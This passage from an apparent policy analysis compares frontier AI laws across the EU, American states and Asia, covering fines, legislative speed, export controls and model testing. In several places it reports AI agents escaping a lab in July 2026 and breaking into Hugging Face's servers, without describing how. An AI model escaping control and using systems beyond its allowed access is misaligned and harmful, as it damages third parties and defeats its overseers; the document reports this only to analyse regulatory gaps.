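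The third premise is that an escape does not itself put a model on the market or into service. Scannell called the idea that it does "a bit of a stretch". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

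Scannell's reading fits the text better. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent that breaks out has not been supplied to anyone. The official's test depends on an incident's effects, which would be a sensible rule but is hard to find in that definition. The Commission's position is stronger as policy, because the exclusion exists to let companies experiment without burdening the public, and that reason no longer applies when an experiment damages someone else's servers.

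Even if all three premises hold, the Commission may still be able to act against the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models with systemic risk in the EU, and Article 55's duties on risk assessment and security already apply to those models. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then treat the escape as evidence of how the company manages models that the Act plainly covers, and would not need to prove that the prototype was ever on the market.

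The companies could argue that a duty to assess one model's risks does not extend to a different, unreleased one. The Commission would then have to show a link between the two, such as shared infrastructure or the same weak monitoring. Its power to fine began on 2 August, after the break-ins, so a fine for July's conduct alone could be challenged as retroactive. A fine for a failure that continued into August, such as an unfiled report or an unrepaired weakness, would be easier to defend.

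### The largest possible penalties

The table compares the maximum fines under each set of rules for a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day. It uses the approximate exchange rates given earlier for China and South Korea.

| Rules | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion | 11 days |
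| California | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, each | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | About 10 minutes, then 32 minutes |
| China (Cybersecurity Law) | 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million | About 15 minutes |
| South Korea | 30 million won, or about $20,000 | About 13 seconds |
| September accord | None | |
| Australia, Britain and Japan | None specific to frontier developers | |

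The state fines can add up over many violations, but only slowly. If courts in the three American states each found ten violations, the company would owe at most $10 million in California and $28 million in each of the other two. The total of $66 million is 0.13% of its revenue and less than a twentieth of the European maximum. California alone would need to prove 1,500 violations to match that maximum of $1.5 billion.

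The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted when it sets the fine. The cap is based on turnover from the previous financial year, so it lags behind the revenue of fast-growing developers. A company that doubled its revenue to $50 billion within a year would face a maximum fine of $750 million, calculated on the earlier $25 billion.

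The American states could not fine anyone for failing to report the summer's break-ins. California had concluded that no report was due, and the other two laws had not taken effect. South Korea's fines were still on hold. The EU is therefore the only jurisdiction in the table where a frontier AI law might still lead to a large fine, though the research exemption could rule that out too.

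## How long governments took to legislate

Four dates show how quickly a law reached frontier developers: its formal proposal, its adoption, the first day developers had a duty under it, and the first day an authority could penalise them for breaching that duty. In the table, adoption means the last vote in the EU, South Korea and Japan, and the governor's signature in the American states. The numbers in brackets are months since the proposal.

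| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First binding duty | First possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 (37) | 2 August 2025 (51) | 2 August 2026 (63) |
| California, SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 (9) | 1 January 2026 (12) | 1 January 2026 (12) |
| New York, RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 (9) | 1 January 2027 (21) | 1 January 2027 (21) |
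| Illinois, SB 315 | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 (5) | 1 January 2027 (11) | 1 January 2027 (11) |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | July 2020 | 26 December 2024 (53) | 22 January 2026 (66) | 22 January 2027 at the earliest (78) |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 28 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 (3) | By 1 September 2025 (6) | None |

Japan adopted its law the fastest, but that law has no penalties. California and New York each took nine months from proposal to signature. New York then gave developers a year to prepare, while California gave them three months.

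The order is different when the laws are compared by calendar date. The EU's duties on frontier developers applied five months before California's, but California could penalise developers seven months before the European Commission could.

### Where to start counting

The EU's figure of 63 months is partly misleading, because the 2021 proposal did not include the rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament added duties for these models to its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, which is a fairer starting date for those rules.

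California's SB 53 also has more than one possible start date. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* traces it to February 2024, when Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. SB 53 itself began largely as a whistleblower bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), and Wiener added requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports in July 2025.

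When introduced in January 2025, Illinois's SB 315 made technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation*. The AI text first appeared in a separate bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which stalled in committee. In May 2026 its sponsor moved the subject into SB 315, which had already had its second reading in the Senate.

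| Law | Alternative starting point | Months to adoption | Months to first duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Parliament's position, June 2023 | 11 | 26 |
| SB 53 | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | 20 | 23 |
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks added, July 2025 | 3 | 6 |
| SB 315 | Loan bill filed, January 2025 | 17 | 23 |
| SB 315 | AI text inserted, May 2026 | 2 | 8 |
| South Korea | New National Assembly, May 2024 | 7 | 20 |

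In the first table, the EU took 39 months longer than California to impose a duty. If the count starts with the Parliament's position and SB 1047, the difference is about three months. The EU was slow to regulate AI as a whole, but once its legislators decided to regulate frontier models, they moved at roughly California's pace.

### Why the number of AI laws says little

Some comparisons look at how many laws a country passed instead of how long it took to pass them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a university research institute, counts 25 national AI laws in the United States between 2016 and 2025, more than in any other G20 country. South Korea has 17 and China has one. China's count is low partly because it regulates chatbots mainly through administrative measures.

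Of the 96 national laws counted in the chart, only South Korea's AI Basic Act appears to put safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. None of the 25 American laws does, and the chart has no entry for the EU.

American states passed 150 AI laws in 2025. Two of them, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, regulate frontier developers. Illinois followed in 2026, becoming the third state with such a law by Morrison Foerster's count.

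The counting method explains much of this. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), the national count relies on searches for terms such as "machine learning", followed by further checks, and counts each law once however much it contains. The state count includes any law whose final text contains the words "artificial intelligence". A count like this can include laws that restrict regulation, such as Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers and AI. Stanford HAI itself warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance.

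### What slows a law and what speeds it

South Korea took longer than the EU to pass its AI law, even though laws usually take longer when more people can block them. The EU's AI Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of 27 national governments, while South Korea has a single legislative chamber. There was also little opposition in South Korea by the end. The final vote was 260 to 1, with three abstentions, according to Bloomingbit's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly*.

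An election delayed South Korea's AI law. Legislators had begun work on it, but their unfinished bill expired when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the new Assembly had to start again and merged 19 bills into one. They passed it within seven months, so they probably reused much of the earlier work.

In New York, the governor took longer than the legislature. The state Senate approved the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 (*As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*, 2025), 77 days after the Senate bill was introduced. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it 190 days after the vote. Before signing, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The compromise required a second bill, which she signed in March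 2026.

The sponsors blamed lobbying for New York's difficulties. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from one of them, described "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". That is an interested party's account, and Hochul said instead that the bill was not specific enough. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 amid industry opposition, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Wiener had advertised SB 53 with the words "No liability". Both cases suggest that industry opposition delays bills by months and that sponsors can shorten the delay by weakening the bill.

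Having many states can speed up legislation, because each can copy definitions and duties from the others instead of writing them from scratch. Illinois modelled its act largely on the California and New York laws, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its Senate passed the text ten days after the first AI amendment to the loan bill, and the House followed six days later by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

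Missing technical standards mostly delay when a law's duties begin, not when the law is adopted. They were one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems. A shortage of qualified auditors can have the same effect. In July 2025 a California committee proposed adding annual audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025)). Legislators later dropped the audits. Illinois chose to start audits in 2028, which gives auditors 18 months from the law's signing to prepare.

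Incidents have so far produced executive action faster than legislation. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Ten weeks later, six companies had signed the White House's September accord, and Newsom issued his order on safety plans the same month. In Congress, the draft text of the SAFE AI Act appeared only in December. A president or governor can act without winning a vote, but neither the accord nor the order changed the law.

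### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure of AI progress called the time horizon. It gives AI agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, not how long an agent can run on its own.

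Between 2019 and 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Progress has since been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR's current estimate for the period since 2023 is a doubling every 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The growth during a law's passage is then:

growth = 2^(days elapsed ÷ days per doubling)

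SB 53 took 359 days from introduction to its first binding duty. In that time, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^(359 ÷ 129), or about seven, with a range of roughly five to eleven across the confidence interval. The RAISE Act will take 645 days, which is five doublings, or a factor of 32, if the trend continues. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the EU's 63 months contain nine doublings, a factor of more than 500.

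These figures are rough. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks when it revised the measure in January. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and that the newest models have no published result. Also, a model that can handle tasks seven times as long is not seven times as dangerous. But large errors would not change the basic comparison, since even at the slowest rate in the confidence interval, the length of tasks models can handle more than quadruples in the year a fast legislature needs.

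### Whether such laws are obsolete on arrival

Scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and *The Moral Check* (2026) likewise contrasts exponential AI development with linear oversight. Critics argue that new AI laws are already obsolete when their duties begin, because legislators write for the models they know and people have moved on to much more capable ones by then.

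How quickly a law goes out of date depends partly on how much it assumes about the models. A training compute threshold can age quickly, but a duty to assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen applies equally to models from 2025 and 2028. Legislators can also update a bill while they debate it. The AI Act would have had no chapter on general-purpose models if the EU had adopted its 2021 proposal within a year, so the delay made the law more up to date.

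SB 53 was less than a year old when it failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in, and its drafting history suggests that the gap arose because legislators narrowed the bill, not because the law was out of date. According to the committee's analysis, the July 2025 draft defined a reportable incident to include loss of control of a model that damaged "rights in money or property". Agents that took over a company's servers might well have met that definition. The final law requires death or bodily injury in such cases. Faster legislation would not have solved the problem, since the earlier draft already had wording that could have covered the break-in.

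A legislature can address the pacing problem by setting a duty in law and delegating power to an agency to update the details. New York gave its regulator such a power, while California's legislators removed a similar one from SB 53. Delegation does not guarantee speed. The US Commerce Department still had not finished its reporting rule for frontier developers when Joe Biden left office.

Legislators could also write the change into the statute in advance. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots, recommends "trigger-based adjustment", in which rules change once an agreed indicator reaches a set level. For frontier models, a law might require stricter security once models could complete a certain class of hacking task. Such a law would depend on a test of that ability, and METR's experience shows how soon models can become too capable for a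 test to measure.

Codes of practice are quicker to write than statutes. The EU's experts took a little over nine months to write the code for general-purpose AI, from September 2024 to July 2025, while the AI Act took 37 months. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May by ten weeks, and the code was published 23 days before the duties it covers began to apply. Revising the code should take less time than writing it, but developers do not have to sign the new version.

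Emergency orders are the fastest tool. In June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to take two models offline within four days of their release. The draft SAFE AI Act would make emergency powers available almost at once, although most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. These orders can only stop dangers officials already know about, so they work best alongside a slower law that requires developers to report what they find.

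### The risk of legislating too early

The opposite worry is that early laws lock in mistaken assumptions. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* describes the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar who described it in 1980. A technology is easiest to change before people understand its effects, and by the time they do, it has become hard to change. The International AI Safety Report, which the California committee quoted, describes the same dilemma for legislators, who may produce useless rules if they act on limited evidence but may leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capability if they wait.

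Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, tried to narrow it in 2025, and then postponed key deadlines to mid-2026, according to Stanford HAI. The law does not concern severe risks, but laws on frontier AI could also need to be revised or delayed if their definitions prove wrong. A defender of early legislation can answer that Colorado found the problems before the main duties applied, and that companies and officials might not have looked for them without a deadline.

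When states copy each other's laws, an early mistake becomes harder to correct. New York and Illinois both closely followed California's definition of a reportable incident. The governor of Illinois signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents reached the internet and went on to break into Hugging Face. All three legislatures would now have to amend their laws to cover a similar attack.

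## Where the United States lagged and where it led

A country can lead or lag in how quickly it acts, the duties it places on developers nationwide, its power to stop a release, its capacity to test models, the reach of its rules over the companies that build frontier models, and its influence on other governments. The United States ranks differently on each, and its federal government and states often differ.

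| Measure | US federal | US states | EU | UK | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on frontier developers | None by statute | California now; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Yes | None | Yes, with fines on hold | Yes, for public services |
| Power to stop a release | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds | None on safety grounds | Yes, but no known use | None | Can order a company to end a violation | Yes, before launch |
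| Capacity to test models | High | Very little | Right of access, but few testers | Highest | Modest | High for content, unclear for severe risks |
| Reach over leading developers | Home government of most | California is home to several | Those that sell in Europe | By agreement | Those that serve Korea | Chinese developers |
| Influence on other governments | Strong | Mainly on other states and Congress | Strong on broad AI laws | Strong on testing institutes | Little so far | Little so far |

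### The case that it lagged

The federal government is behind the EU, South Korea and China in setting binding national AI rules, and level with Britain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary", with binding rules coming from the states and from laws on particular industries. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act in 2020, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the act coordinates federal research and creates no comprehensive rules for private companies.

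The federal government also gave up a lead. The reporting duty in Biden's order applied from early 2024, about a year and a half before the EU's duties on models began, but Trump revoked the order.

The federal government has since worked against state laws too. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, attributes the rollback or narrowing of laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas to Trump's order of December 2025. Colorado's law on high-risk systems was the US law most similar to the EU's high-risk rules. A court blocked it in April 2026 after a developer sued, and in May the state replaced it with a version that kept disclosure requirements but dropped impact assessments and the duties related to discrimination. The lawsuit makes it hard to tell how much the order contributed.

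The federal government relied on companies' promises and good judgement instead of imposing duties on them. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, but no authority could have compelled it to do so, as CSIS points out, and another company might have released the model. Anthropic itself argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, according to Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

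The US government stopped a release faster than any other Western government has. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. The letter covered any transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release.

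This power has a weak legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Neither had been used to justify a worldwide ban before. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. A bill pending in Congress at the time would have granted power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls on 30 June, so the court may never rule on the question.

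In the related field of chip export controls, the United States has had binding rules for years. Since October 2022, American chipmakers have needed a license to sell their most advanced AI chips to China, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends is-informed letters about chips, often before it publishes a wider rule. These controls can slow Chinese developers by limiting their training compute, but they place no safety duty on American developers, who can train any model they like on lawfully bought chips. The department has also moved to loosen its policy, announcing in May 2025 that it would rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which would have extended export controls to model weights.

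The United States therefore lagged in setting rules, but not in willingness to intervene. A developer in Europe can read its duties in advance and challenge a fine in court, whereas Anthropic did not learn what the American government required until it received the letter.

### The case that it led

California appears to have been the first jurisdiction to require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. The AI Act does not require developers to tell the public how they manage systemic risks.

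Illinois then became the first American state to require an independent audit. The EU has no exact equivalent. CSIS notes that the AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models, and that its code of practice requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Illinois's annual audit has no such exceptions, but it checks the company's compliance and does not test the model.

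Dunne argues that the draft Great American AI Act would be more onerous than EU law because it requires an outside assessment where the EU accepts a manufacturer's own declaration. But self-declaration applies under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, not its rules for frontier models, so Dunne is comparing rules for different kinds of systems.

A more basic objection is that three states passed these laws despite federal attempts to prevent them. That matters when judging how well Washington governed, but less to developers, because the state laws cover every major American laboratory. Dunne expects companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, which would make the three laws a national standard in practice.

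The federal government itself has a better claim to have led in testing. By mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. European authorities had nothing similar. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April, and only Germany's said it was in talks with the company. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the German agency had not been able to test the model, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it and published its findings. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute.

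The gap has narrowed since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. It got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release. The Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, so it is unclear whether the new powers led to it. Staffing is still thin, with only a little over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 employees working in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

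The United States is ahead of the EU in testing but behind Britain, whose institute has far more money and publishes more of its findings.

Jurisdiction is the largest American advantage. Most leading developers have their headquarters, staff and computers in the United States, so American authorities can regulate a model while it is still in training. The EU's AI Act generally applies to a model only once its developer puts it on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the Act, told Politico that the EU was sidelined over Anthropic's Mythos model because the company had not released it there. EU guidelines treat some internal use as a market release, for instance when a company needs the model to provide a service in Europe, but the Commission would have to prove that such use took place inside a company on another continent.

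The United States has jurisdiction over AI companies because they are based there, so that jurisdiction is more an opportunity to regulate than an achievement. China has the same opportunity with its own developers and requires them to file before launch. Congress has not used its jurisdiction, which supports the charge that the United States lagged. The executive branch has used it without a statute, affecting Anthropic's customers in June and British testers in September.

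### Who borrowed from whom

The EU's laws often spread to other countries, a pattern that scholars call the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* distinguishes two forms: other governments copy an EU law, or companies apply EU standards everywhere because that is easier than keeping separate versions of a product.

Few governments have copied the AI Act. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that Peru had AI laws resembling it and that only Canada and Brazil had similar drafts. Canada's bill has since died. South Korea's act combines EU-style rules for high-impact systems with the American compute threshold.

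The EU's code and the American state laws both centre on a safety framework, a risk assessment and incident reports. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required a written safety protocol, in August 2024, a month before experts began drafting the EU's code. AI companies had promised similar documents in Seoul that May. This timing suggests that California did not simply copy the EU.

CSIS explains this as "coevolution". Biden's order set a compute threshold in October 2023, while EU negotiators were working on their chapter on general-purpose models, and both the negotiators and the states used it as a benchmark. Some of the same people then worked on both the EU's code and California's legislation. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after Newsom vetoed it, began chairing one of the code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another group and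 co-wrote the California report that led to SB 53. Companies such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied on all of these texts.

CSIS has a reason to play down European influence, because it wants Congress to adopt the states' approach and warns the US government not to see that approach as an import. But Caroli, its lead author, might just as easily have wanted to claim credit for the EU's AI Act, which she had worked on, and the sequence of events supports her. The clearest case of California following the EU is its law on labelling AI-generated content, which is not a frontier safety rule. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that the state moved the law's start date to 2 August 2026 to match the AI Act.

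It is harder to establish whether EU rules change what American companies do at home. They plausibly could, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so a safeguard trained into a model to satisfy the Commission will usually protect Americans as well. Companies can much more easily vary paperwork and release dates by country. An Oxford study cited by CSIS found that companies' published frameworks closely match the EU's code, but many companies had such frameworks before the code existed, so the code may have followed the companies. Better evidence would be a developer that changed its practice in America because of a European duty, but such cases are difficult to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is too early to assess in detail how the European, Korean and Californian rules affect companies' conduct.

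European rules might also influence American court rulings. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that a judge could treat a company's failure to follow the code as a lack of reasonable care. They name no case where this has happened.

### American pressure on the EU's rules

The United States also tried to influence EU rules. In spring 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter opposing the draft code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter.

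*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The groups found that the working groups' chairs invited developers, including 15 American companies, to dedicated workshops, while civil society groups could do little more than upvote questions with emojis. A Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring". Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati also report that leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft near the end of the drafting.

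Privileged access does not prove that the companies got what they wanted. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weakening of the code. CSIS records one result, a narrower duty to use outside evaluators, but the duty survived the industry's objection that it went beyond the Act. Companies also had influence because of how legislators had written the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that legislators added general-purpose AI late and left its provisions underspecified, so the code had to settle much of the substance.

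The pressure continued over the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the industry's lobbying papers. DigitalEurope, an association whose members include the largest American technology companies, had asked the EU to delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after standards were available. The Commission proposed a delay, and the final law delayed the rules by 16 months for most companies.

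The industry got much of what it asked for, but this does not show that its request caused the delay. European companies and member states had also complained, and the standards were missing, as Cooley explains. The industry also lost on two points, since the new dates do not depend on the standards and Meta's call to pause the whole Act failed.

The US government also made trade threats. In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations, according to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*. In November Lutnick offered the EU a deal on steel and aluminium in return for looser technology rules. Teresa Ribera, a vice president of the Commission, answered that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg Government's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). The Commission had, however, already proposed the Omnibus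 five days earlier. CEPA reported that American trade officials had also warned they would act against other countries that pursue "an EU-style strategy". American pressure probably helped to delay the high-risk rules. It may have done more to discourage smaller countries from writing such rules at all, though this is hard to confirm because laws that were never proposed leave little evidence.

### Do lighter rules explain American leadership in AI?

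*EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* (Fattahi 2025) puts AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and €19 billion in the EU, a gap of nearly six to one. Opponents of regulation often point to such figures, but the cost of complying with the EU's duties on general-purpose models cannot explain the 2024 gap, because those duties began only in August 2025. Investors may have stayed away because they expected the rules, though the American lead is older than that. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seven months before the European Parliament voted to add general-purpose models to the AI Act.

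Britain has no frontier AI statute. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment there at $4.5 billion in 2024. The American total was 24 times as large, though the American economy is only about eight times the size of Britain's. Light rules were not enough to bring British investment to the American level. Strict rules have not stopped Chinese companies from building the strongest open models, though they must get a regulator's approval before launching a chatbot.

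Other explanations fit these facts better. Fattahi mentions the loss of European AI talent, and The Decoder adds shortages of computing capacity and growth capital. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, has said that Europe's main problems are a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation. He apparently still sees some harm in regulation, since he joined other European executives in July 2025 in asking for a two-year pause of the Act's main duties. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that looser rules could entrench foreign companies in markets they already dominate.

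There is little evidence on the cost of compliance. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a high-risk system costing about €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of compliance work, or about 4% of its price, plus up to €7,500 for verification. The Commission was forecasting the cost of its own proposal, which did not yet cover frontier models. As a rough illustration for those models, a developer that employed 50 people on EU compliance at $500,000 each would spend $25 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 8% for one with $300 million. The safety duties could therefore be a significant burden on a European start-up at the frontier while hardly affecting the American leaders.

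Companies have also launched some AI products late in Europe. Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about four months after the American launch, following questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta withheld a model that could interpret images that year, during a dispute over training on Europeans' data. These delays disadvantaged European users, but they arose under privacy and competition law before the AI Act's duties for AI models applied. Companies that dislike a law also have a reason to blame it for delays with several causes. American rules can also keep products from Europeans, as the export directive did with Fable 5.
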